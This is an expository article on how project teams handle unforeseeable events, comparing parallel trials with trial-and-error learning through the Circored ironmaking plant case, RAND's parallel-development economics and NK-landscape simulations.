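# Parallel trials and trial-and-error learning in projects that face unforeseeable events

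## Projects that meet events nobody could list in advance

Project management is the planning and direction of temporary work toward a particular result, such as a ship, a drug or a new kind of factory. Much of it is preparing for things that might go wrong, but some projects run into events that nobody on the team could have listed beforehand. Engineers call these events "unknown unknowns", or "unk-unks". According to *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture* (Loch, Solt and Bailey, 2006), the term has been used for decades in aerospace, electrical machinery and nuclear power. Management researchers recommend two main responses. A team can try several approaches in parallel and keep the best one, or it can pursue a single approach and rework it as surprises appear. Much of the theory comes from Christoph Loch, Michael Pich and Arnoud De Meyer, who worked together at the business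 school INSEAD and repeatedly use the example of an ironmaking plant in Trinidad.

### The Circored plant

Circored is a process for turning iron ore into iron without a blast furnace. Hot, pressurized hydrogen strips the oxygen from fine ore particles as they circulate in a reactor, and machines then press the iron into briquettes that steelmakers can melt. Using powdered ore avoids the costly step of binding it into lumps first. The German engineering firm Lurgi Metallurgie developed the process and verified it in a laboratory-scale prototype. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, put its cost advantage at about 10 percent, a large margin in an industry that competes on cost. Lurgi formed a joint venture with the American mining company Cleveland-Cliffs and the steelmaker LTV to build the first industrial plant, designed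 to produce 500,000 tonnes a year.

The partners estimated business scenarios and drew up detailed risk lists, which gave the expected impact of each risk along with preventive and contingent actions. Construction started in 1997, and the first phase of start-up, at reduced pressure and temperature, went very well in February 1999. Loch and colleagues report that dust then circulated where it should not have, material stuck to the pipe walls, and the ore flowed differently than the engineers expected. Whenever the team solved one problem, another appeared just downstream. Each attempted fix took days, because the operators had to cool the plant, remove the explosive hydrogen, make the change and reheat the plant. Most of the problems the team met were not on the risk lists, and hardly any of the listed problems occurred.

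According to Cleveland-Cliffs' *Form 10-K* (2001), the builders finished the plant in April 1999, but it could not sustain briquette production and the owners suspended the start-up in May 2000. A five-week test that began on July 1 went well, but its results led them to replace the discharge system, which feeds hot iron to the briquetting machines. LTV withdrew its financial support while the test was still running. The two remaining partners then estimated that the plant needed another $45 million, which Cleveland-Cliffs (2000) divided equally among equipment, working capital and start-up costs. They restarted the plant on March 8, 2001, almost two years after construction ended. *Cliffs Announces Trinidad Plant Startup* (Cleveland-Cliffs, 2001), issued seven weeks later, reported that the plant was running at budgeted rates and had exceeded its design output in a test.

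For more than a year, the project manager kept reporting new unexpected problems to the board and promising that this time the team would fix them. The team lost its credibility, and new leaders took over in the spring of 2000. They introduced more sophisticated methods, but their predecessors had already fixed or at least found the plant's worst faults. De Meyer and colleagues consider the result a major technical success that competitors with rival technologies did not achieve, but they report that the careers of several competent people suffered.

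The plant succeeded technically but not commercially. Stahl + Eisen's *Experiences from the Circored plant in Trinidad* (2022), an account that favors the process, reports that the plant produced more than 300,000 tons of high-quality iron and reached up to 105 percent of design capacity before the owners idled it. AIST's *ISG Completes Purchase of HBI Facility in Trinidad and Tobago* attributes the shutdown to depressed prices and changes in the joint venture, among other factors. Cleveland-Cliffs recorded losses on the venture of $13.3 million in 2000 and $19.3 million in 2001.

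The Circored case is limited as evidence. The filings confirm the delays and the faulty discharge system, but the claim that the risk lists missed most of the problems rests on the researchers' own case work. They also wrote the case up for teaching, and the stated objectives of INSEAD's *Cleveland Cliffs Inc. and Lurgi Metallurgie GmbH* (2002) include an understanding of "the limits of risk management". Because the researchers chose Circored as an illustration, it doesn't show how common such projects are.

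### Kinds of uncertainty

De Meyer and two colleagues adopt the textbook definition of a project as a sequence of activities in a temporary endeavor to create a unique product or service. Another common definition adds that the outcome must be well defined. In *Managing Project Uncertainty*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that draws on a study of 16 projects, they object to this addition because it assumes that everyone can identify the tasks at the outset and keep to one vision throughout. Risk usually means the implications of significant uncertainty for the level of performance a project can achieve. Practitioners divide it into the probability that an event will occur and the impact it would have.

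Many factors affect how a project turns out, including technical variables, competitors' moves, customers' tastes and stakeholders' interests. De Meyer and colleagues sort these factors by how much the team knows about them. The mildest case is variation, in which each influence is small and the team need only allow for some scatter around its targets. Their example is building a cruise ship. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, observed this at St. Nazaire in France, where some 2,000 people from 500 subcontractors may work at once, building the restaurant, the casino and the swimming pool side by side. Coordinating them is hard, but shipbuilders know the design well and can build the parts quite separately, so a good schedule with some slack in time and money is enough.

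Under foreseeable uncertainty, the team knows which events could matter but not whether they will happen. At Ladera Ranch, a project worth several hundred million dollars in Southern California, a construction team moved millions of cubic yards of earth to prepare ground for houses and streets. The team wanted to move the dirt the shortest possible distance from where it dug to where it filled. Moist earth requires more excavation and takes longer to settle, and some soils need gentler slopes, which leave less flat ground to build on. Geological studies did not establish the moisture level and exact soil type at every spot.

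The team could in theory have written a plan for every case, but it skipped this to save effort. The cases multiply quickly because a cut in one location affects the fill in another. If each location can be moist or dry and can have one of two soil types, there are four possibilities per location, and ten locations give 4<sup>10</sup>, or just over a million, combinations. So the team dug, looked at what it found and planned again, meeting every week to decide whether the path or the target should change. The project leader wanted his people to make decisions in the field without reporting back each time, a principle he took from his time in the U.S. Marine Corps. Pich and colleagues point out that this kind of replanning still relies on the team's initial picture of the project.

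The difficulty at Ladera Ranch came mostly from complexity, meaning the number of interactions among the factors that affect the outcome. Under unforeseeable uncertainty, by contrast, the team does not know some of the factors at all, so it can neither plan for them nor give them probabilities. Unforeseeable events were rare at Ladera Ranch, though the team sometimes found prehistoric ruins or a rare species, which changed the whole operation. At Circored, dealing with such events was the team's main work for two years. Loch and colleagues argue that complexity can also produce unk-unks, even when each part of a system behaves predictably, and that people may struggle to work out the cause afterward.

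The word "ambiguity" means different things in different fields. In economics and decision theory, it often describes situations where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Schrader, Riggs and Smith (1993), in *Choice over Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Technical Problem Solving*, used it for a deeper kind of ignorance. In their terms, a problem solver who understands the structure of a problem but lacks the values of its variables faces uncertainty. At the first level of ambiguity, the solver knows the variables but not how they relate. At the second level, the solver does not even know which variables matter. Pich and colleagues followed this usage, applying "ambiguity" to a team's lack of awareness of events or causes. Economists call that condition "unawareness" or speak of "unforeseen contingencies".

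| What the team lacks | Usual term in economics | Term in Schrader and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, though it knows the possible outcomes | Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity | Uncertainty |
| Some of the factors that matter | Unawareness, or unforeseen contingencies | Ambiguity, level 2 |

Schrader and colleagues also argue that people partly choose how much ambiguity they face. In their example of a coin toss, a player can simply assume even odds. The player can also assume that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and estimate it from trial tosses, which makes the problem one of uncertainty. Or the player can ask whether the coin is bent, whether the manner of throwing matters, and whether the coin might land on its edge, which reopens the list of relevant variables. Pich and colleagues apply the idea to projects, where a team that picks a new technology over a proven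 one exposes itself to unforeseen events. The Circored partners did this when they built a plant around a process that had run only in the laboratory. De Meyer and colleagues add that companies have good reason to make that choice, because competitors quickly copy simple projects and compete the profits away.

### Why a risk register cannot hold an unk-unk

A risk register is a table of things that might go wrong. For each event, the team writes a description, estimates the probability and impact, and plans what to do before it happens and what to do if it does. Each step requires someone to have thought of the event. If an engineer at Circored had written "dust circulates in the wrong part of the plant", the team would have had a foreseeable risk to assess and prepare for. An event stops being an unk-unk once someone enters it in the register. However long the register grows, it therefore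 contains only foreseeable risks, and the team proceeds on assumptions it doesn't know it is making about everything else.

Searching for risks is still worthwhile. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management* (2015) holds that organizations that actively look for unknown unknowns are more likely to turn them into known unknowns. A team can also record areas where it lacks knowledge, even if it can't say what might happen there. Pich and colleagues suggest entries such as a hunch that regulation could affect the project in some way nobody can yet specify. Loch and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider diagnosing unforeseeable factors a contradiction in terms, but this objection is weaker when the team is trying to identify only an area of ignorance and not the event itself. The move from laboratory to factory at Circored looks like such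 an area. The partners could have budgeted time and money for surprises there without predicting that material would stick to the pipes.

De Meyer and colleagues argue that conventional risk management can do harm in a novel project, because a thorough list of risks gives the team an unwarranted belief that it has dealt with all of them. The detailed plan becomes an objective in its own right. Companies then appoint managers for their skill at planning and control, and sign contracts that prescribe a path to the goal. When the plan has to change anyway, investors and partners take the change as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. The Circored board's growing frustration fits this claim about investors and partners well. It is weaker evidence that risk lists create false confidence, since nobody compared the team with a similar one that had no lists, and the lists did not cause the trouble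 with the pipes.

The broader figures that De Meyer and colleagues cite have a similar weakness. In a study of 60 large engineering projects, Roger Miller and Donald Lessard found that 45 percent met most of their objectives and 19 percent fell short without a crisis, while owners had to restructure 16 percent and abandoned 20 percent. Unforeseeable events could explain many of these disappointments, but so could poor management, which De Meyer and colleagues say they cannot exclude.

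Another possible way to deal with surprise comes from organizations that must avoid accidents, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied how their crews watch for tiny deviations and contain them before they spread. De Meyer and colleagues admire this habit of mind but doubt that it solves the problem, because it requires people to know the correct state of every component. An operating power plant has such a state, but Circored had not yet reached one in 1999.

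### Three responses

Pich and colleagues use the term "instructionism" for following a plan made in advance. The plan can include spare time and money, and it can branch, with a different action for each signal the team expects to receive. It is still instructionist because the team settles the possible actions, or at least the picture of the world from which it derives them, before the signals arrive. De Meyer and colleagues compare this to climbing a known mountain with a map and a weather forecast. The climbers can choose a route, bring the right equipment and agree on the conditions under which they will turn back. Instructionism is sensible for the cruise ship, since anything more elaborate would cost money and bring little benefit.

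Trial-and-error learning means changing the plan, and if necessary the goal, as unforeseen information appears. Here the climbers face an unknown mountain in unknown weather, and they work out the route as they see the terrain. They need more experience than the first party and more freedom to decide on the spot. Suppose they conclude that the peak is too difficult in these conditions and propose climbing a lower one nearby. If the sponsor radios back that he wants people who meet agreed targets and don't make excuses, he may get them killed. The Circored managers faced milder pressure of the same kind. This learning changes the current project while it is under way, unlike a review held afterward to improve the next one. Trial-and-error learning is slow and often meets resistance, because a team has to admit that its picture of the project was wrong, build another and plan again.

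Selectionism, or the use of parallel trials, means pursuing several approaches independently and keeping the best once the results are in. De Meyer and colleagues imagine a military plane that has crashed in the jungle of Laos with a nuclear bomb aboard. The intelligence services cannot locate it in that terrain, guerrillas are nearby, and speed is essential, so commanders send seven search parties at once and offer a large reward to whichever finds the bomb. Nobody needs to predict the right route or explain afterward why it worked. Drug companies likewise develop backup molecules in case the leading one fails. The reward encourages each search party to try hard, but it also gives each one a reason to hide what it has learned from the others. Pich and colleagues therefore recommend that the losers share in the winner's gains.

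A company running parallel trials can drop the weaker ones early or keep them all going until the unforeseen factors have emerged. Early selection saves money, but the company may discard an approach that would have suited the conditions that emerged later. Loch and colleagues consider late selection better when a project is complex and its unforeseeable uncertainty is high, provided the company can afford to keep every trial going.

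### How researchers can compare the responses

A team can sometimes choose between learning and parallel trials on cost alone. Few companies would build several prototypes of an airliner at tens of millions of dollars each, and Boeing sold the first flying 777 as a commercial product. In other markets learning is the more expensive option, for instance when a public test would reveal a new product to competitors. A team that can afford both can combine them, stopping some trials and passing on what it learned from them. The choice is harder when the costs are similar or unknown. Pich and colleagues conceded in 2002 that nobody had precise rules for such cases and that their own theory still needed empirical tests.

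Researchers have since studied the question using several methods. They can use a mathematical model to show which response works better under stated assumptions, and why, but not whether real projects meet those assumptions. Simulation can handle projects with too many interacting factors to solve on paper. It also lets researchers raise complexity while holding unforeseeable uncertainty fixed, which no manager can do in a real project, but it includes only the surprises that the programmer built in.

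Case studies examine real surprises and let researchers trace how a team noticed and responded to them, but they are limited because each project happens only once. Nobody built a second plant with a rival design alongside Circored, so researchers cannot tell whether parallel trials would have reached steady production sooner.

Surveys of many projects, such as the one of 65 startups in Shanghai that Loch and colleagues cite in support of the theory, can show whether teams that matched their response to their circumstances did better than teams that did not. But managers choose their own response, and an able manager may both choose well and succeed for unrelated reasons. Experimenters can avoid that problem by assigning people to a response at random, but the tasks are usually small, the deadlines short, and the surprises devised by the experimenter. Records of contests, where many teams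 attack the same problem, directly show how far the best of many attempts exceeds a typical one, but they seldom show how far one team would have got with the same total budget and more time to learn.

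## Theory of project knowledge and the value of parallel trials

Pich and colleagues wrote their 2002 article because researchers were recommending all three responses to project managers, but nobody had explained when each applied. The article describes all three in one mathematical model and explains their differences by what a team knows about its project. It does not calculate what each response costs or earns. About forty years earlier, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the U.S. Air Force, had worked out when parallel development is profitable, but they assumed that developers could assign probabilities to the results.

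### The project and the team's picture of it

The model starts from the state of the world, ω, which contains every factor that might influence the outcome, from a regulator's intentions to the way hot ore flows through a pipe. Ω is the set of all possible states. The team chooses a network of activities *A*, meaning a set of tasks with their order and timing, from the set 𝒜 of networks open to it. Activities change the world, and the causal map *M* gives the state that results:

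ω′ = *M*(ω, *A*)

The payoff function Π depends on both the final state and the activities that led to it, because two teams can reach the same result at different expense. A team that knew ω and *M* exactly, and could do the computation, would choose the network with the highest payoff Π(*M*(ω, *A*), *A*). The critical path method, a scheduling technique from the late 1950s, solves a special case in which planners know every task and its duration and want only to finish as early as possible.

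Real teams distinguish events rather than individual states, and each event *X* is a group of states. 𝓕 is the collection of events that the team can anticipate, and a basic event is one that the team cannot split further. If the team has thought only about moisture, it has two basic events, moist ore and dry ore, and each contains many states that differ in ways the team has not considered.

| In the world | In the team's picture |
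|---|---|
| A state ω, which includes every relevant factor | An event *X*, which groups states the team does not tell apart |
| The causal map *M*, from states to states | An approximate map *M̂*, from events to events |
| The payoff the project actually earns | An expected payoff, calculated from *M̂* and the team's subjective probabilities *P* |

This picture can fail in two ways. 𝓕 is "payoff adequate" if, for every basic event *X*, every pair of states ω<sub>1</sub> and ω<sub>2</sub> in *X*, and every network *A* in 𝒜,

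Π(ω<sub>1</sub>, *A*) = Π(ω<sub>2</sub>, *A*)

In words, states that the team lumps together must be worth the same to it whatever it does. The team may be ignorant of any number of facts, provided that none of them would change the payoff. The map *M̂* is "transition adequate" if, for every event *X*, every state ω in *X* and every network *A*,

*M*(ω, *A*) ∈ *M̂*(*X*, *A*)

Transition adequacy requires that the state that actually follows from the team's activities be among those the team expected. This is a fairly weak condition, because a map that allowed any outcome after any action would satisfy it. A team that meets it does not rule out anything that can happen, but its probabilities may still be wrong.

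### Why a contingency plan needs both

As work proceeds, the team receives signals *y* about the state of the world. A policy π, the model's version of a contingency plan, is a rule that turns signals into activities, so that *A* = π(*y*). Pich and colleagues use the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's result that, with adequate information, the best policy chooses for each signal the activities with the highest expected payoff given that signal.

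A hypothetical plant earns 50 if all goes well. There is an even chance that the ore will be moist, which costs the owners 20 unless they spend 5 to run a dryer. Always running the dryer gives an expected payoff of 45, and never running it gives 40. If the team measures the ore and runs the dryer only when necessary, the expected payoff is 47.5, so the measurement is worth 2.5 minus its cost. In the model, the value of monitoring is the expected payoff of the best policy minus that of the best fixed plan.

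Now suppose that hot ore can also stick to the pipes, which would cost 80, and that nobody has thought of this. Wider pipes would never clog, but they cost 15 more. With standard pipes, the basic event "dry ore" contains some states worth 50 and others worth −30, so 𝓕 is not payoff adequate. By the team's calculation, standard pipes are worth 15 more than wider ones, and further work on the moisture plan will not change that. If an engineer had thought of sticking and put its probability above 15/80, or about 19 percent, the team would have calculated that the wider pipes were worth more.

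The team might instead have sticking on its list but wrongly believe that it cannot happen at the plant's operating temperature. In that case 𝓕 is adequate and *M̂* is not. When pressure builds up in the pipes, the policy has no branch for the signal, or the operators blame a faulty gauge. Bayesian updating cannot correct the mistake, because it multiplies the prior probability by a factor, and a prior of zero stays zero. The team also cannot calculate how far its policy falls short of the best one, because it would need to know the missing event or cause.

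Pich and colleagues attribute inadequate information partly to unawareness and partly to complexity, which need different remedies. Scanning for unfamiliar signals may reveal an unknown factor, but it does little for a team that knows all the factors and cannot work out their combined effect.

### How learning and selection change the problem

A team that learns still tries to find the best policy, but it revises the picture of the project that it uses to find it. Learning starts when the team sees a signal that doesn't fit its predictions. In the plant example, the engineers would open a clogged pipe, split "dry ore" into states with and without sticking, and recalculate the best policy. They may then decide to replace the pipes or to run the plant at a lower temperature, an option that had no purpose before.

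Some learning comes from deliberate experiments that test how actions affect outcomes. A team can use the gains from earlier experiments to estimate the value of another and stop when that estimate falls below the cost, but this assumes that the returns to learning are predictable. Other learning is opportunistic and depends on someone noticing that new information changes the team's understanding of the project. According to Pich and colleagues, learning works badly when signals are too expensive or too poor to learn from, when each discovery forces a radical and costly redesign, or when a series of revisions fails to approach a good solution in a reasonable time.

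Under selectionism, the team puts forward *m* policies, observes what each one earns and keeps the best. Its payoff is

max<sub>*i* = 1, …, *m*</sub> Π(*M*(ω, π<sub>*i*</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>*)), π<sub>*i*</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>*))

This expression is a maximum because the team keeps only the highest result. It contains the real map *M* rather than the approximation *M̂* because the team compares realized payoffs, not forecasts. The team can also run the trials one after another until a result passes a target, in which case *m* is the number of trials it happened to need.

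The same ω appears in every term of the maximum, which limits what parallel trials can do. If the owners build two plants with standard pipes and the ore sticks, both plants clog and the better one is still a failure. If they build one plant with standard pipes and one with wide pipes, they can keep the wide-piped plant. Each policy comes from someone's understanding of the project, so policies that share an unexamined assumption give little protection if that assumption is wrong. The expression also leaves out the cost of the trials.

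### The price of parallel development

RAND's interest in parallel development grew out of studies of military aircraft. *Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) investigated the histories of many postwar fighters and bombers and most postwar engines. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), RAND's economists objected to the Air Force's centralized approach and to analysts who tried to specify an entire weapon system before development began. *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (Klein and Meckling, 1958) argued that a developer should start with a course of action compatible with many finished products and narrow the choice as work proceeds, rather than choose among the products themselves.

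Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, turned this advice into a model for deciding how many competing projects to run. He found the case for parallel projects clearest where the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. But if time was not very important, he thought more background research should come before any development effort.

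*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example from Nelson's 1961 article about developing a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether it is a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, or a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good, so the chance that all *n* prototypes are poor is 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column below adds $1 million for each month of development, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

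| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to 3 in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Three are best when the cost of delay is included. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option in the bottom row of the table, where the developer builds a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor too. This option has the lowest development cost but takes much longer. On these figures, it is the best choice when a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

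Scherer also calculated how many trials to run when success is rare. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If the developer must run every trial in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of at least one success. If the developer can spread the trials over two years and stop after a success, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials and has an 83 percent chance of success. Expected development time rises from 1 year to 1.42 years, but profits are substantially higher. A third or fourth year adds little. In this calculation, the developer learns nothing from one trial about the others, so the gain comes entirely from canceling trials that a success has made unnecessary.

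In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) studied actual projects and a computer simulation, a year after publishing a simpler model. They considered tasks where success in any one approach would be enough. A manager who pursues several approaches gets better information for the final choice and a hedge against failure. If each independent approach has a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *m* works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so further approaches add little to this hedge once success is nearly certain. But a manager who wants the best possible result may have reason to continue after several approaches have worked.

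Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the best mixture of parallel and sequential tests for a designer with *N* candidate solutions, exactly one of which is right. Each test costs *c* and shows whether one candidate is right, and each round of tests adds a delay cost of *d*. The designer should test the candidates in batches, starting with the most likely. The best number of batches is ½ + √(¼ + 2*cN*/*d*), rounded down, minus one, with a minimum of one.

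With 24 equally likely candidates, tests that cost 1 and rounds that cost 4, the formula gives three batches, of 12, 8 and 4 candidates. The designer stops after any batch that contains the solution. The expected cost is about 23.3, compared with 28 for testing everything at once and 62.5 for testing one candidate at a time. Cheaper tests favor larger batches. In the pharmaceutical industry, new methods cut the cost of making and testing a compound by orders of magnitude, and companies went from perhaps 5 or 10 compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. Faster tests favor smaller batches, because the designer loses little by waiting for each result.

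Interactions among parts can make the number of candidates enormous. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke borrow Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who must find the whole combination at once faces 100<sup>10</sup> possibilities. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials separately, in about 500 tries altogether.

The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. A 1999 draft of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* concluded that they favor parallel testing, because the designer learns less from each round and so needs more rounds. The published abstract gives the opposite result. In both versions, the designer has a fixed list of candidates and knows that one of them is right. Testing such a list is not trial-and-error learning as Pich and colleagues describe it, because no test can add a candidate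 or reveal a requirement the designer missed.

### When to stop adding trials

The value of keeping the best result is easiest to calculate when payoffs are normally distributed. Suppose independent trials have payoffs with a standard deviation of 20, and each trial costs 3. The expected best payoff of *m* trials exceeds the mean by 20 times the expected maximum of *m* standard normal draws. That expected maximum is about 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.16 for five.

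| Trials | Expected best, above the mean | Gain from the last trial | Expected best, minus the cost of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | −3.0 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 2.7 | 8.3 |

The fourth trial adds 3.7 and costs 3, so it is worth running. The fifth would add only 2.7, so the team stops at four. RAND's researchers similarly concluded that the value of additional trials falls quickly after three or four, according to Lenfle, who cites Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960).

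The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the stopping point depends on the numbers. If the cost stays at 3, the team should run seven trials when the standard deviation is 40 but only two when it is 10. The stopping point also depends on the shape of the distribution. With an exponential distribution, which has many modest payoffs and a few large ones, and the same standard deviation of 20, the *m*-th trial adds 20/*m* and the team should run six trials.

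Scherer found that innovations have even more unequal payoffs. In the samples he cites, the most profitable tenth account for 48 to 93 percent of total profits. He simulated development as darts thrown at a board of 100 highly unequal payoffs. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, net earnings were still rising at 100 throws, the most he tried. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws earned more than 40 did. Results varied widely with luck, and near the break-even cost Scherer concluded only that the best number lay between 15 and 40. His simulated developer also collects every distinct payoff hit, as a company might with several products on the market, so a team that can use only one design has less reason to run more trials.

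These calculations require a known distribution, which a team facing unk-unks does not have. The team cannot justify a standard deviation of 20, a bell-shaped curve or even a list of the outcomes. Unforeseen factors could make the results more varied than the team expects, which would favor more trials. They could also affect every trial in the same way, which would make additional trials less valuable. If the payoffs in the normal example have a correlation of 0.5, because half of their variance comes from shared causes, the second, third and fourth trials add about 8.0, 4.0 and 2.6, and the team should stop at three. Scherer warns of such shared influences when one organization runs all the trials and favors certain broad technical approaches.

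The timing of the choice has a similar effect. The table assumes that the team sees each trial's final payoff before it chooses. If it chooses early, using a test whose results correlate at only 0.5 with the final payoffs, each gain in the table falls by half. The third trial then adds 2.8, and the team should run only two. A test held before the unforeseen factors have appeared may well predict payoffs this poorly, which strengthens the case for choosing late.

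### The biological analogy

Pich and colleagues use biology to check whether their list of responses is complete, since organisms also face environments they cannot predict. In the analogy, the payoff is the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach the next generation, and the genes are a policy shaped by the species' past conditions. Some species avoid uncertainty by living in stable places such as parts of the deep sea. Others carry contingent instructions, such as growing fur in winter. An animal's immune system and intelligence allow it to respond to events for which its genes hold no specific instructions, while many simpler species produce large numbers of varied offspring, a few of which survive. Three billion years of evolution have led to the same strategies, and Pich and colleagues write that "this is evidence that there are no other fundamental strategies."

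A company pays for each failed trial, whereas nobody has to finance the offspring of a prolific fish, most of which die. Biologists contrast species that produce many offspring with species that produce few and protect them. Ellerman, in *Parallel Experimentation*, compares this with an engineering designer's choice between installing spare units and improving the components of one. Pich and colleagues include only the prolific species in their comparison, but protecting a few offspring resembles making one project sturdier, which a manager might well prefer to running several.

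Ellerman draws another lesson from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who noticed that breeders divide their animals into partly separate herds. Unusual traits can develop within each herd, and the breeder then crosses a superior animal into the others. This crossing spreads improvements, but too much of it would make the herds alike. Pich and colleagues allow for this mix of separation and exchange, since they recommend that parallel projects share information. Wright's theory is disputed, and Ellerman acknowledges that other leading geneticists saw no need for a special explanation of this kind.

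The classification of the strategies is a more serious difficulty. The diagram sorts them by whether the organism learns and whether it relies on one policy or on selection among many. Every conceivable strategy falls into one of the four resulting boxes, so no discovery in biology could have shown the list to be incomplete. Instructionism, the box for a single policy without learning, includes some responses that have little in common with a contingency plan.

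One of them is avoidance, which in a project means defining the task more modestly, with proven technology or fewer features. Its biological counterpart is a species in a stable habitat. Pich and colleagues place such species under instructionism because a nearly fixed set of actions is enough where little changes. They warn that these species can suffer badly if the habitat suddenly changes.

Safety margins of time and money also count as instructionism, but they can work against events that nobody foresaw because they don't depend on the cause. Six spare months cover a delay whether it comes from clogged pipes or a strike. The team cannot calculate the right margin from its own list of foreseen events, though records of overruns on comparable projects offer some guidance.

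Robust design means choosing something that performs acceptably under many conditions. In the plant example, the wider pipes earn the same whether or not the ore sticks. Payoff adequacy depends on the activities open to the team, so if the owners rule out standard pipes, the picture with only moist and dry ore becomes adequate again. The engineers know no more than before, but this gap in their knowledge no longer affects the payoff. Pich and colleagues would probably call this instructionism too, since they count performance beyond what a product seems to need as a form of slack. A design can be robust against some unlisted events and fragile against others, and the team cannot be sure which kind it will meet. Lempert, in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends looking for actions that are robust across a wide range of views,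 but analysts still have to state the views they compare.

The list is therefore complete only if instructionism covers everything a team settles in advance. Under that broad definition, the warning that instructionism will probably fail when information is inadequate is too sweeping. It applies to a contingency plan that omits the event that occurs, but a project with a generous reserve or a sturdier design may still succeed. A manager deciding between learning and parallel trials should also estimate the cost of a single project with more slack or a less ambitious technology.

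## Simulations of when parallel trials beat learning

A manager choosing between parallel trials and learning needs to know how much each is likely to earn, which depends on how the parts of the project interact. Pich and colleagues' equations do not provide these estimates. Sommer and Loch (2004) simulated the choice in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*. They wrote that neither strategy researchers nor project management researchers had compared the two responses for projects that are both complex and open to unforeseeable events. Their simulation treats problem solving as a climb across a landscape, an idea management researchers borrowed from biology.

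### Landscapes with one peak or many

The best-known landscape of this kind is the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. In its simplest form, a design consists of *N* factors, each with two possible settings, 0 and 1. Each factor contributes something to the payoff, and its contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other factors. The payoff of a design *a* is the average contribution:

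Π(*a*) = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, settings of the *K* factors that interact with *i*)

Researchers usually draw each possible contribution at random. Ten factors give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, designs. If *K* is 0, each factor has two possible contributions, so 20 random numbers determine the payoffs of all 1,024 designs. If *K* is 9, each factor has 1,024 possible contributions, one for every design. Researchers can therefore raise *K* to make a project more complex without adding factors.

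In the landscape picture, each design is a location and its payoff is the height of the ground. Two designs are neighbors if they differ in one setting. A local search starts at some design and changes one setting at a time, keeping each change that raises the payoff. It stops when no single change would help. That point is a local peak, which may be much lower than the highest peak.

When *K* is 0, there is only one peak, and the searcher can reach it in at most *N* changes by finding the better setting of each factor separately. When *K* is *N* − 1, any change replaces every contribution with a new random number, so the payoffs of neighboring designs are unrelated. A design is then a local peak if it is the best among itself and its *N* neighbors, which has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). A landscape with ten factors therefore has about 1,024/11, or 93, local peaks on average.

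Suppose an ironmaking plant earns 5 with its present pressure, ore size and pipe width. Changing any one of these makes it earn less, but changing all three would raise its earnings to 9. Engineers who test one change at a time will reject all three and stay at 5. *Dealing with complexity* (2015) describes the same difficulty for a manager who has to change a company's activities after a large shock. A change at one stage of production may require changes at other stages, so the manager can't find the best combination by improving each stage separately.

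Parallel trials help because searches that start in different places can end on different peaks. If each search has an even chance of reaching a peak that the team would accept, four searches give a better than 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the landscape is so rugged that each search has only a 10 percent chance, the team needs 22 searches to pass 90 percent. De Meyer and colleagues say it is well established in computer science that more complex problems justify more parallel trials. These calculations assume that the team can measure the true payoff of every design it tries.

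### Adding factors that the team cannot see

Sommer and Loch dropped that assumption. Loch and colleagues describe the underlying model, in which *N* factors, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>N</sub>*, affect the payoff but the team knows only the first *n*. The team treats the other *N* − *n* factors as if they had fixed default values, without realizing that it is assuming anything about them. Writing a bar over each default value, the payoff that the team believes it will earn from its actions *A* is

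Π(*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w<sub>n</sub>*, *w̄*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, …, *w̄<sub>N</sub>*, *A*)

The project's actual payoff depends on the true values, which match the defaults only by chance. The team also overlooks actions that make sense only to someone who knows about the missing factors. In the earlier plant example, the engineers assume by default that ore flows freely, so they don't consider a coating to keep it from sticking.

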